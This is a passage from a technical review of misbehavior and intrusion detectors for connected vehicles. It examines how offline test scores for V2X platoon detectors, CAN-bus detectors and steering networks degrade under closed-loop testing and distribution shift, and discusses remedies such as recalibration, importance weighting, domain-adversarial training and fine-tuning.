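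If the remaining 0.77% is a share of the 9,600 runs, it corresponds to 74 runs. Franceschini reports that all of them were replay attacks, but only 25 replay attacks missed the 1 s deadline. At least 49 platoons would therefore have crashed even though the detector raised the alarm within a second, so a good detection score does not guarantee safety. Kalogiannis and colleagues likewise note that sophisticated attacks on their platoons could still cause instability or a crash after detection.

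The first campaign provides some evidence that the emergency response, in which the cars open up their gaps and switch to ACC, doesn't cause collisions of its own. Position offset, speed offset and random speed caused no collisions in that campaign, with or without the defense. In most of those 3,600 runs, the platoon went through the whole response safely.

The second campaign is less clear on this point. Franceschini and colleagues list position offset both among the attacks that never cause a collision and, a few lines later, among those that cause one in 80% of the runs. They report collisions in about 63% of the runs for the two replay attacks. The overall rate would be 46% if three attack types were at 80%, and 56% if four were. The reported overall rate of 58% fits better if position offset and eventual stop both belong in the 80% group.

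How many collisions a detector can prevent also depends on how the cars use the messages. The Brescia cars used the Ploeg controller and switched to radar only after an alarm. Until then, they presumably calculated the distance to the car in front from its reported position, so a frozen position was very dangerous. Kalogiannis and colleagues used the same controller in the same simulator, but their cars measured distance and speed with radar and took only the acceleration from the messages. In their tests, false positions or false speeds alone never made a Ploeg platoon crash. Part of the Brescia improvement may therefore come from switching to radar, which the cars in the other study used from the start.

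The attacks that worked against the radar-equipped platoons are a greater concern for the Brescia detector. False reports of strongly negative acceleration caused crashes, and so did combined attacks, which falsify position, speed and acceleration so that the values agree with each other. The Brescia network mainly learned to spot values that contradict each other. Of the eight attack types in its training data, only data replay is similarly consistent, and the network handled that type worst.

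### Test frameworks in which cars react

Before the Brescia simulations, Kalogiannis and colleagues built Artemis, an extension of Plexe that can run a detector during the simulation through a link between C++ and Python. It also supports countermeasures such as falling back to ACC with a larger gap. An older framework, F2MD, runs detectors during a simulation and reports suspicious cars to a central authority, but its evaluation covers detection and reporting rather than how cars move.

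In 2026, Gaber and colleagues added a much larger set of attacks and traffic in which one car's reaction can affect another. Their 76 attack profiles cover false positions, speeds, headings and vehicle dimensions, as well as replays, floods of messages, invented vehicles and false emergency braking. Three programs in the receiving car can respond to messages. One follows the car ahead, one handles warnings of emergency braking and one looks for conflicts at intersections. If they output different speeds, a fixed order of priority determines which one the simulator applies to the car. The car's next message reflects its new movement.

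In one encounter, a stationary car falsely reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind it requested a speed of 18 m/s, accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. In another encounter, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A started to move in response and correctly reported this in its next message. Car B received that message and also started to move, although it never acted directly on a false message in this sequence.

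In this chain, car A moves strangely but its messages are true, so a detector in car B should label them "genuine". Logs like VeReMi's contain no such examples, so a network trained on them might classify car A as an attacker. In the Brescia platoons, this problem can arise when the second follower receives messages from a first follower that is reacting to a false leader.

The collision counts are harder to interpret. Gaber and colleagues ran eleven one-hour simulations with 1,870 cars each. Of these cars, 150 could react to messages, and 374 were attackers in the attack cases. Even the simulation without attacks had 66 collisions, perhaps partly because the reacting cars drove without the simulator's usual safe-speed check. Attacks on speed raised the total to 105, while the other cases ranged from 60 to 76. If collisions occur roughly independently, two counts near 66 will typically differ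 by about 11 by chance, so only the result for speed stands out. All the simulations used the same traffic scenario and random seeds.

The number of collisions can also stay the same while their causes change. With all the attacks combined, there were again 66 collisions, but in seven of them at least one car was acting on false information when it happened. Encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 s rose from 794 to 859, which is suggestive but could also be chance. Gaber and colleagues plan to add a misbehavior detector but haven't done so yet.

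Paired runs show more clearly what caused a failure. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that turns a written description of a traffic situation into a simulation and runs each scenario with two versions of the tested car. One acts on the received messages, including the faulty ones, and the other acts on the true state of the traffic. The framework attributes a failure to communication only if the first car fails and the second stays safe. It then removes faults until it finds the smallest set that still causes the failure.

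It also rejects scenarios in which a fault would be too weak to matter. Suppose an application accepts information up to 0.5 s old, and messages arrive every 0.1 s with a delay of 0.02 s. Losing four messages in a row makes the information at least 0.42 s old, which may have no effect. Losing five makes it at least 0.52 s old, which exceeds the limit and must affect the application. The detector tests could use a similar check to exclude, for example, position offsets of zero.

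Wu and colleagues test warning and assistance applications, not misbehavior detectors. But their pairing would work for a detector too, with four runs for each random seed:

| | Alarms ignored | Alarms obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| No misbehavior | Risk of ordinary driving | Harm from false alarms |
| Misbehavior | Harm from the attack | Harm that remains |

The Brescia group ran only the bottom row, with the detector off in the left-hand cell. Comparing the two cells seed by seed would show, for example, whether the response ever turned a harmless attack into a crash. The overall fall in the collision rate from 58% to 2% could hide such cases.

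The frameworks differ mainly in which parts of the loop they close:

| Framework | Messages change driving | A detector runs live | Its alarms change driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi | No | No | No |
| F2MD | Not evaluated | Yes | Not evaluated |
| Artemis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brescia platoons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaber and colleagues | Yes | Planned | Planned |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

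### Real vehicles and recorded messages

All of these results come from simulation. Cars that send CAMs are already on European roads, and Kalogiannis and colleagues mention several field tests of platooning, so Franceschini's 2024 statement that experiments with real vehicles were "still impossible" in this field seems too strong as a general claim. However, sending false messages to cars in public traffic would be hard to justify.

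Much of the test sequence doesn't require vehicles to drive on the detector's output. A team could record genuine CAMs on a highway and run them through the vehicle's software to measure false alarms on real driving with real sensor errors. It could also alter some of the recorded messages to measure detection. This would replace the log replay and part of the fourth test, but not the closed loop, because the recorded cars can't react.

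The detector could also run in a moving car without controlling it. This would quickly show whether the offline false alarm rate holds in real traffic. At that rate, 1.1% of windows, a car that received ten messages a second from a single neighbor would have a false alarm about every 45 seconds. At the lower message rates that the CAM rules prescribe for most driving, it would have one every few minutes.

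Closed-loop testing would naturally start on a test track. The receiving car's own software could insert the false values after checking the message's signature, so that no false message is sent by radio. The car in front would drive normally while the following car responded to the simulated attack. A safety driver could take over if the alarm came too late.

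## How large the gap has been in other vehicles and industrial systems

The Brescia detector's binary detection rate fell by only about one point between stored city data and live highway platoons. Other systems have lost far more. Three neural networks that steer a car passed most of their offline tests, but strayed too far from the lane center in most of the same scenarios once they controlled the car. Some detectors of attacks inside a vehicle missed every attack when moved to another car model, and others flagged all the normal network traffic.

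### Steering networks

One of the clearest comparisons comes from *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), which tested three networks from a 2016 competition. Each network takes images from a forward-facing camera and outputs a steering angle.

The group ran 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, and tested each network offline and online. Offline, the network predicted the steering angle for stored images from a correctly steered drive, and its score was the average error. Online, the network steered the simulated car, and its score was the car's largest distance from the center of the lane. Scores below 2.5° offline and below about 1 m online counted as acceptable.

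| Network | Acceptable offline | Acceptable online | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 75 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 66 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 60.0% |

In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online. The two exceptions were close to the limits, and in both cases the road was too short for the car to drift further. The offline and online tests used the same networks, scenarios and simulator, so the comparison isolates the effect of the closed loop.

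Errors accumulate online because each one leaves the car slightly off course and the next adds to that, whereas an offline error on one image has no effect on the next image. In one scenario, the offline error stayed below 1° on every image, yet online the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane center.

A network's own steering errors can create a covariate shift. If a car's front wheels point 1° too far to one side and its axles are 2.7 m apart, it drives along a circle with a radius R of about 155 m. After s meters it is roughly s²/(2R) off course, which is 0.3 m after 10 m and 1.6 m after 22.5 m, a distance it covers in 2.7 s at 30 km/h. The network can steer back, but it has to do so from off-center images, which are probably rare in recordings of human drivers who kept to their lane.

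The choice of limits explains some of the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues treated the steering error as a fixed error in the direction of travel, so 2.5° over 22.5 m gives a deviation of 1 m. But a lasting steering error keeps turning the car, and the circle formula gives a deviation of about 4 m at 2.5°. The offline test was also lenient because it used an average, which can hide a few bad seconds. However, the limits don't affect the correlation between the two scores, which was below 0.5 for all three networks.

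The group then looked for conditions under which the offline test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule they found was that the two tests agree for Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement at the side, which held 71% of the time. For Autumn on curved roads, the tests disagreed in 95% of cases.

Ul Haq and colleagues also measured the shift from real to simulated images separately, by matching 92 simulated drives to stretches of real driving with similar steering angles. The average error changed by 0.7° for Autumn and 0.6° for Komanda, but by 2.0° for Chauffeur, whose average error on the real test images was 1.4°. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. That conclusion seems too strong for Chauffeur, since a third of its pairs differed by more than 2.5°.

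In a closed loop, a misbehavior detector that raises only one alarm doesn't influence the car until that alarm, so small errors can't gradually push the car off course as they can with a steering network. But the chance of a false alarm still grows with time. At the Brescia network's offline false alarm rate of 1.1%, a follower that classifies 240 independent genuine windows in two minutes has a 1 − 0.989²⁴⁰, or 93%, chance of at least one false alarm, after which the car leaves the platoon permanently. A detector that let cars rejoin after an alarm would be more like the steering networks, because each decision would change the driving it classifies next.

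### Detectors inside the vehicle

The electronic control units in a car exchange messages over a shared line called the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. Each message has an identifier (ID) and up to eight bytes of data, but no proof of who sent it. An attacker who gains access, for example through the diagnostic port, can inject false messages. Researchers have trained many detectors to find these messages.

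These detectors face a severe shift when moved to another car. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the frame format is standardized, but the meaning of the messages differs greatly between manufacturers and even between models. An ID that carries engine speed in one car may carry something else in another, so concept shift is possible as well as covariate shift.

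Lampe and Meng (2023) published *can-train-and-test*, a dataset for measuring the gap. They recorded three Chevrolets and a Subaru with six drivers and included nine kinds of attack. They made every recording start on the same date so that a detector couldn't learn which day the attacks took place. The dataset has four parts, each with one training set and four test sets, one for each combination of known or new vehicles and known or new attacks.

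Their benchmark includes these results for the first part. The figures are F1 scores, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R:

| Classifier | Known vehicle, known attacks | New vehicle, known attacks | Known vehicle, new attacks | New vehicle, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 0.444 | 0.000 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| K-nearest neighbor | 0.325 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.314 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

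Extra Trees, a method that combines many decision trees, caught 30% of the attack messages in the familiar setting and none on a new vehicle. Changing only the vehicle or only the attacks made all three classifiers nearly useless. Even so, the accuracy of Extra Trees fell only from 99.2% to 97.4% on the new vehicle, because 97.45% of the messages there were genuine.

Scores are low and vary even on known vehicles and attacks. A single decision tree scored 0.09 on them in the first part of the dataset and 0.62 in the fourth. Because these classifiers' scores were already low, the benchmark can't show how much a good detector's score would drop under distribution shift.

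Lampe and Meng's own ranking is much more favorable, but misleading. They name BIRCH, a clustering method, as the best model on the new vehicle, with an F1 score of 0.962. Its recall equals its accuracy, which suggests that the reported scores are averages over both classes, weighted by class size. BIRCH's published scores match those of a model that never raises an alarm, which would have a weighted recall of 0.9745, a weighted precision of 0.9745² ≈ 0.950 and a weighted F1 of 0.962.

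In *KD-GAT*, Frenken, Bhatti and colleagues (2025) trained a network that represents message traffic as a graph. Its compact version reached 99.97% accuracy on the older Car-Hacking dataset, recorded from a Hyundai Sonata, but the method did worse on can-train-and-test. The researchers attribute this to class imbalance, with 36 to 927 genuine messages for each attack message. Imbalance does make detection harder, but the test sets also contain new vehicles and attacks, so shift may have contributed.

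The near-perfect score on Car-Hacking is not strong evidence of a good detector. In *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026) report F1 scores above 0.99 on every attack in that dataset with a simple rule that only checks for an unknown ID, an unusually frequent ID or a byte that never changes. *A Robust Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection System for In-Vehicle Network Security* (2024) reports more encouraging F1 scores of about 0.81 to 0.95 for attacks held out from training, but it uses the same four attack types as Car-Hacking, so an easy dataset may explain this result too.

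### The same attacks in two cars

In most comparisons between datasets, both the car and the attacks change. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested five kinds of detector on seven datasets, one of which applies identical attacks to recordings from an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. On that dataset, the effect of the car depended heavily on the method. A detector that learns which vehicle states usually occur together had an F1 score of 89% on the Clio and 30% on the Astra, while one based on message frequency and other statistics had 85% on the Clio and 79% on the Astra.

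Koltai and colleagues seem to have trained the detectors from scratch on each dataset. If so, their results measure how well a method works when trained on a different car's data, which is a less demanding test than moving an already trained detector to that car. For detectors that output a continuous score, they also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

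Performance also dropped sharply from synthetic to real data. CANet, which uses a separate LSTM for each message ID, had an F1 score of 88% on SynCAN, a synthetic dataset, and 16% on ROAD, recorded from a real vehicle on a test stand. Adjusting its settings did not close the gap. Koltai and colleagues suspect that CANet suits the few, similar signals in SynCAN better than the varied signals of a real car.

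Part of such a drop can come from label shift, because precision falls when attacks are rarer, which lowers the F1 score. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of genuine cases left unflagged, avoids this problem. CANet's balanced accuracy fell from 91% to 70%, compared with 50% for a random detector, so CANet did get worse, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

A detector can also flag too many cases as attacks. On a dataset from a Kia Soul, the detector based on vehicle states had an F1 score of 80% and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. A detector that flagged everything would get these scores if two thirds of the cases were attacks.

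### Moving a finished detector to another car

Hegde and colleagues did test detectors without retraining them. Their method calculates 14 features for each message ID, such as the time between messages and the variety of byte values. It then expresses each feature relative to normal traffic with the same ID:

r = (x − μ) / (σ + 0.000001)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature x for that ID. The detector trains only on normal traffic and flags windows with unusual values of r. Its threshold allows false alarms in about 1% of normal windows.

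The detector's false alarm rate was 100% on every other dataset it was moved to. Results between individual cars depended on how many IDs they shared. A Hyundai Sonata and a Kia Soul share 22 IDs. In tests between them, the detector still caught 94 to 98% of attacks but flagged 25 to 47% of normal windows. It flagged everything in tests with a Chevrolet Spark, which shares only two or three IDs with the other cars.

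The formula itself may contribute to these false alarms. If every message with a certain ID is eight bytes long in the training car, σ for the message length is zero. A seven-byte message with the same ID in another car then gets a value of −1,000,000. This is a more extreme version of the scaling problem with elapsed time in the Brescia data, where live values also fell outside the training range.

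Recalibrating the detector on the new car's traffic brought the F1 score back to between 0.66 and 0.88, except on one dataset, where it reached 0.15. Much of the loss therefore came from an outdated baseline. Hegde and colleagues also tried a model that ignores IDs. Its F1 score averaged 0.14 over 30 moves between datasets, but was only 0.48 even without a move.

The paper concludes that the method transfers from Car-Hacking to ROAD for targeted attacks, but that test recalculated the baseline from the normal traffic at the start of each recording. The result therefore supports using the same method in another car if the baseline is recalculated there. In the test without recalibration, the finished detector did not transfer.

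Extra Trees had learned the patterns of particular attacks, so on a new car it missed them all and raised few false alarms. Hegde and colleagues' detector had instead learned the patterns of normal traffic, so it flagged a new car's traffic as a continuous attack. A team that tracks only missed attacks or only false alarms could overlook one of these failures. The Brescia network trained on both genuine and false messages, so it could fail either way on an unfamiliar road.

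Distribution shift can also occur within a single car. Lampe and Meng recorded traffic both while driving and in accessory mode, when the engine is off and many control units are silent. They expect a detector trained only on driving traffic to raise many false alarms in accessory mode. The Car-Hacking dataset has a related flaw. Its attacks took place in a stationary car and its normal traffic comes from driving, so a detector could score well by recognizing whether the car is moving.

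### Industrial plants and point-adjusted scores

Data from an industrial plant can shift over time even when the detector stays in the same place. SWaT and WADI, two widely used datasets from water-treatment and water-distribution test plants in Singapore, each contain a period of normal operation followed by a shorter period with attacks. Researchers usually train a detector on the first period and test it on the second, so the results combine its response to new attacks with its response to any drift in normal operation.

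A small drift can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a tank's level is more than three standard deviations from its training mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them cause false alarms. If operators then keep the tank one standard deviation fuller on average, the false alarm rate rises to 2.3%, more than eight times as high.

Point adjustment, a common way of scoring such detectors, can hide this kind of loss. It counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them, but it still counts false alarms one reading at a time.

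For example, take a plant that records one reading a second. Attacks last ten minutes each and make up 12% of the test period. A useless detector flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one of the 600 readings in an attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so its adjusted recall is 99.8%. Its false alarms amount to 1% of the normal readings, or 0.88% of the total, which gives an adjusted precision of 93%. The same calculation for a detector that flags only 0.1% of readings shows another problem:

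| Readings flagged at random | Ordinary F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Generating ten times as many random alarms increases the adjusted score from 0.62 to 0.96. A detector's adjusted score could therefore go up if drift caused it to raise more false alarms.

The argument for point adjustment is that an operator needs only one alarm per attack. The Brescia tests also counted one alarm as a success, which is reasonable for a car that responds to the first one. But point adjustment distorts the score because it counts one lucky hit as 600 correct readings and one false alarm as a single error. Reporting the share of attacks detected together with the number of false alarms per hour avoids this distortion. The random detector that flags 1% of readings would then be shown to detect nearly every attack but raise about 36 false alarms per hour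 of normal operation.

Scoring whole windows can inflate results in a similar way. Koltai and colleagues, like Hegde and colleagues, label a window as an attack if it contains at least one attack message. In one of Koltai and colleagues' datasets, this labels every window longer than 1 s as an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 score.

### Vehicles that share sensor data

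In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data or lists of detected objects, so a car can react to something hidden behind a truck. An offline test can combine stored recordings that match exactly in time and position. On the road, the data arrive late and the sender's estimate of its own position and direction is slightly wrong.

A common score for car detection divides the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap by the total area they cover together. Researchers often count a car as correctly detected only if the score is at least 0.5 or 0.7.

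| Error | Displacement | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s delay, car driving at 50 km/h | 1.4 m lengthwise | 0.53 |
| 0.1 s delay, car driving at 100 km/h | 2.8 m lengthwise | 0.24 |
| Sender's heading off by 1°, car 50 m ahead | 0.9 m sideways | 0.35 |

Each row assumes the network located the car perfectly in the sender's own data. All three detections would therefore pass offline with a score of 1, but two of them would fail even the easier limit when live. The receiving car can correct for delay by predicting how objects move, but the correction depends on having the right speed and direction for each object.

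A simulator that delivers data instantly and gives every vehicle its exact position has none of these errors, so moving from simulation to the road adds them to any difference in the sensors themselves. They also matter for misbehavior detection, because a car that checks shared objects against its own sensors can mistake an honest sender with a heading error for one that falsifies positions.

### The measured losses side by side

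| System | What changed | Offline or familiar score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: Autumn | The network controls the car | 59% of scenarios acceptable | 16% |
| Steering: Chauffeur | The network controls the car | 83% of scenarios acceptable | 20% |
| Steering: Komanda | The network controls the car | 73% of scenarios acceptable | 16% |
| CAN bus: Extra Trees | New vehicle | F1 0.44 | 0.00 |
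| CAN bus: Extra Trees | New attacks | F1 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| CAN bus: vehicle-state detector | Clio to Astra, apparently retrained | F1 0.89 | 0.30 |
| CAN bus: CANet | Synthetic to real data, apparently retrained | F1 0.88 | 0.16 |
| CAN bus: detector with a baseline for each ID | Sonata and Kia Soul, not retrained | About 1% false alarms intended | 25 to 47% |
| CAN bus: detector with a baseline for each ID | Other datasets, not retrained | About 1% false alarms intended | 100% |

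The rows can't be ranked by the size of the loss. The steering scores count whole scenarios, while the CAN bus scores count single messages or windows. The F1 scores also depend on how common attacks are in each test set, and the last two rows show only false alarms, for which a higher number is worse. Even within the steering rows, the offline and online verdicts use different measures and limits, so a fall from 83% to 20% doesn't mean the network's steering angles became four times less accurate.

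## Reducing the gap before deployment

Teams can avoid some of these losses, as Hegde and colleagues did by recalibrating their CAN bus detector on each new car. The choice of remedy depends mainly on what data a team has from the road where the detector will run:

| Data from the live road | Remedies | Shift they can correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relative inputs, matching message rate, windows with an attack onset, varied roads, drivers and attacks | Any shift that the team foresees and can simulate |
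| Unlabeled messages | Importance weighting, domain-adversarial training | Covariate shift, where training and live inputs overlap |
| A few labeled windows | Fine-tuning | Concept shift too, if the inputs can separate the cases |

### Changing the inputs and the training data

The simplest way to reduce the gap is to train the network on relative positions, as the Brescia detector already does. The detector's good live results suggest that this helped, but neither Brescia paper compares the detector with a network trained on absolute positions.

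A team could also make the position input independent of speed and message rate. The program would predict each position from the previous message, then divide the prediction error by the distance the car should have covered. A frozen position gives 13.9 m / 13.9 m = 1 for a city car at 50 km/h and 1 Hz, and 2.8 m / 2.8 m = 1 for a platoon car at 100 km/h and 10 Hz. A genuine message gives a value near 0 in both cases. The denominator needs a minimum value because a stationary car's expected distance is zero.

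Some evidence from real messages supports checks of this kind. In *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*, Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022) compared each field of a message with a value derived from the other fields. They added simulated attacks to four datasets from field tests, and the system detected about 85 to 95% of the attacks.

Matching the training data's message rate to that of live driving would correct the support mismatch in elapsed time between messages. Interpolating VeReMi from 1 to 10 Hz would do this poorly, because nine of every ten messages would be invented and an attacker's random positions would change gradually instead of jumping. Simulating the traffic again at 10 Hz is better, and *VeReMi* describes a generation process that others can reproduce.

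The vehicle could instead use only some of the messages it receives for each window. If it stores the last 41 messages from a sender, it can build each window from the newest message and those sent 1, 2, 3 and 4 s earlier. The elapsed times then match the training data exactly, and the detector can still decide after every message. However, the detector needs 4 s of messages before its first decision, and each attack produces 40 mixed windows instead of 4. The Brescia papers test neither option.

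Mixed windows are easy to add to the training data because VeReMi stores the true values alongside the transmitted ones. A program can take five false messages and replace the first one to four with their true versions, which simulates an attack that starts partway through the window. The team then has to decide how to label windows in which an attack ends. Under the Brescia rule, each window gets the label of its last message, so a window with four false messages followed by a true one would be labeled "genuine".

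In *Attacks detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Neural Networks*, Bernardeschi, Dini and colleagues trained a network on attacks that begin during a run. They simulated a car that follows another using adaptive cruise control, and altered its sensor readings rather than its messages. The lead car's acceleration followed a sine wave whose frequency, phase, offset and amplitude they could vary. They simulated 3,000 runs of 100 s without attacks and another 3,000 for each of three attack types. The trained network detected attacks with 94% accuracy.

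They argue that randomness in the attacks and the driving helps a network generalize, but the 94% isn't evidence of this without a comparison to a network trained on less varied data. The attacks also started exactly one third of the way through each run, and the windows were 2 s long. An attack that continued to the end of the run therefore always began at the same point in the 17th window, about 1.3 s in. Onset times also need to be random relative to the window.

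VeReMi's NextGen dataset would supply varied roads and drivers, but no published results show how much the variety helps. A fair test would train one network on city windows and another on a mix of city and highway windows, then run both on a highway absent from their training data. Both training sets would need the same number of windows, since the second network might otherwise do better simply because it had more data.

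The attack code also needs to generate varied attacks. If it draws training offsets uniformly up to VeReMi's limit of 300 m, only about 3% are below the Brescia platoons' limit of 10 m. Drawing them log-uniformly between 1 and 300 m raises that share to 40%.

A more radical option is to train the detector without attack data. *PAMPOS* (Kalogiannis, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2026) trained a transformer on genuine trajectories only, so that it learns normal movement and treats deviations as misbehavior. Such a detector can't overfit to one version of an attack. But because it learns only from genuine driving, a new road could cause many false alarms, as a new car did for the CAN bus detector.

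### Importance weighting

Once a team has unlabeled live messages, it can give more weight to the training windows that resemble them. Let e(x) be the detector's expected error on input x. Its live error is the sum of P_live(x)·e(x) over all inputs. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same on both roads, so e(x) is too. Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) gives

live error = Σ P_live(x)·e(x) = Σ P_train(x)·w(x)·e(x), where w(x) = P_live(x)/P_train(x)

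The right-hand side is an average over training data, so multiplying each training window's loss by w(x) trains the network to minimize its live error using only labels from the old road.

Suppose there are only slow and fast windows, with these invented figures:

| | Share in training | Share live | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 1% |
| Fast | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 10% |

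The unweighted training error is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. With weights of 0.125 and 4.5, it is 0.8 × 0.125 × 1% + 0.2 × 4.5 × 10% = 9.1%, which equals the live error of 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%.

The drawback of weighting is that the result depends mostly on the few fast windows. A common estimate of the effective number of windows is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 246 for the 1,000 training windows in this example.

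The classifier that separates training from live windows can be used to compute the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a training window a probability c of being live, that window's weight is w = c/(1 − c). A training window with c = 0.9 gets a weight of 9.

Weighting each training window by P_live(x)/P_train(x) fails for the Brescia data because the elapsed times of complete training windows and complete live windows don't overlap. Every complete training window has P_live(x) = 0 and so a weight of zero, which makes the weighted loss zero whatever the network outputs. At the live values, P_train(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined, and no other choice of weights would help because the training data contain no complete windows with those elapsed times.

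Removing the elapsed-time column wouldn't be enough. The relation between position and speed also depends on the message rate, so the team would have to match the rates first. Even then, the weights would concentrate on the fastest city cars, and the method would fail again if none of them drove at highway speed.

Label shift has a simpler correction, which weights each training window by w(y) = P_live(y)/P_train(y). If 20% of training windows and 99% of live ones are genuine, genuine windows get a weight of 4.95 and misbehaving ones 0.0125. The team needs to estimate how common misbehavior will be, which unlabeled messages don't show directly.

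### Domain-adversarial training

Another use of unlabeled messages is to train the network so that its internal features look the same on both roads. Domain-adversarial training does this with two classifiers:

1. Shared layers turn each window into a set of features.
2. A label classifier uses the features to name the misbehavior. It trains only on the labeled windows.
3. A road classifier uses the same features to guess whether the window came from the training data or the live road.
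4. The road classifier learns to guess correctly, while the shared layers learn to make it fail. They minimize L_label − λ·L_road, where each L is a classifier's loss and λ sets the balance between the two.

If this works, the label classifier can no longer rely on anything that differs between the roads. But the method can fail badly when the two roads have different proportions of misbehavior. If the features had exactly the same distribution on both roads, the label classifier would raise alarms equally often on both. About 80% of the balanced Brescia training windows are false, compared with about 1% of the live ones, so at least three quarters of live windows would trigger false alarms. Aligning the live messages only with the genuine training windows would reduce this problem.

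Alignment can't correct concept shift either. It may even make the features of a frozen position on the highway more like those of a car stopped at a red light, which has the opposite label.

Results from related systems are mixed. *Securing Swarms* (2025) combines adversarial training with clustering and other methods to detect attacks on systems that use the robot software ROS2. Its accuracy was 98% on the labeled source data and 87% on the unlabeled target data. These two figures alone don't show how much the adaptation contributed, because that requires knowing the detector's accuracy on the target data without it. *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Attack Traffic Classifier for Intelligent Connected Vehicle* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies domain adaptation to attack traffic in connected vehicles, where labels are scarce.

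The method can also be unstable. *Cross-Protocol Domain Gap in Internet of Things Intrusion and Anomaly Detection* (2026) moved a detector from internet traffic to Bluetooth Low Energy without target labels, and the results varied strongly with the random seed. They improved when the equivalent of the road classifier was used to choose when to stop training. A team without live labels can't tell which seed produced a good detector, so the average over seeds is a better guide to expected performance than the best run.

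Matching features across datasets can make a driving model less accurate. The clearest example from vehicles is *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026), which adapts vision-language models that plan a car's path. One method it tests reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of features, without an adversarial classifier. In one setup, using this method alone raised the average position error from 4.275 to 9.657 m. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning made 17 of 18 results slightly worse, by 0.01 to 0.09 m. The study attributes the method's failure to its overwriting parts of the model that had worked on both datasets. The study's own method, which changes only the parts where it locates the shift, did better than all the other adaptation methods.

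### Fine-tuning on a few labeled windows

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on labeled windows from the new road. It can correct concept shift because the new labels show, for example, that a window without movement now means a frozen position instead of a stop at a red light. If the inputs don't differ between the two cases, more labels can only change which case the network gets wrong.

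With few labels, changing only part of the network is usually safer. *Move What Matters* (2026) does this for cooperative perception. It trains its models on about 11,000 simulated frames, then adapts them to real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit, with labels for 10% of the target samples. The adaptation updates only small added modules and the final decoder.

The study also tests adaptation to two other datasets, one simulated with roadside units and one recorded by two real cars. Misbehavior research could use a similar set of targets, because a method that works on a new simulated layout may still fail on real sensor noise. By contrast, *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* uses VeReMi in its experiments, so it provides little evidence about a move to another message rate.

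Labels for a platoon detector are easy to get in simulation. On real roads, a team can create them by recording presumably genuine messages and falsifying some. The fine-tuning and test windows should come from different drives. After fine-tuning, the team should also retest the network on the old road, since it may now do worse there. Mixing some of the original training windows into the fine-tuning set reduces that risk.

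### The Brescia hybrid detector

In 2025 the Brescia group added physical checks, which need no training data. A July preprint describes this hybrid detector, and Ghiro and colleagues published a journal version in 2026. The figures below come from the preprint.

The network shrank from about 311,000 weights to 39,000. A new first layer detects patterns in pairs of consecutive rows, which let the group reduce the LSTM from 256 to 64 units. The network now receives only the magnitude of the acceleration, so the heading fault in Franceschini's training code can no longer affect it. The detector uses sliding windows and outputs a result after every message.

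Alongside the network, the rules compare each message with the previous one from the same sender. From the previous position p, speed v and acceleration a, they predict the new values after a time Δt:

- predicted speed: v̂ = v + a·Δt
- predicted position: p̂ = p + v·Δt + ½a·Δt²

They can't predict acceleration, so they check its rate of change, called jerk. Each check gives a score of 0 if the value is plausible, 1 if it is implausible, and something in between if it lies between two bounds:

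| Check | Score 0 up to | Score 1 from |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 8 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Speed error | 10% of predicted speed | 25% |
| Position error | 20% of expected movement | 30% |
| Sender's distance | 200 m | 220 m |

The preprint's graph shows the scores reversed, with 1 meaning plausible, but its formula for the verdict only makes sense with the scores as given here. The rules flag a message if its average score across the N checks is at least 1/N, so one complete failure is just enough to flag it.

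### Confidence and the fusion rule

Each half of the hybrid outputs a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network's confidence comes from dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the units in two layers. Networks normally use dropout only in training, but the hybrid keeps it on and classifies each window ten times. The label with the highest average score wins. The confidence is close to that label's score if all ten passes give nearly the same score, and much lower if the scores vary.

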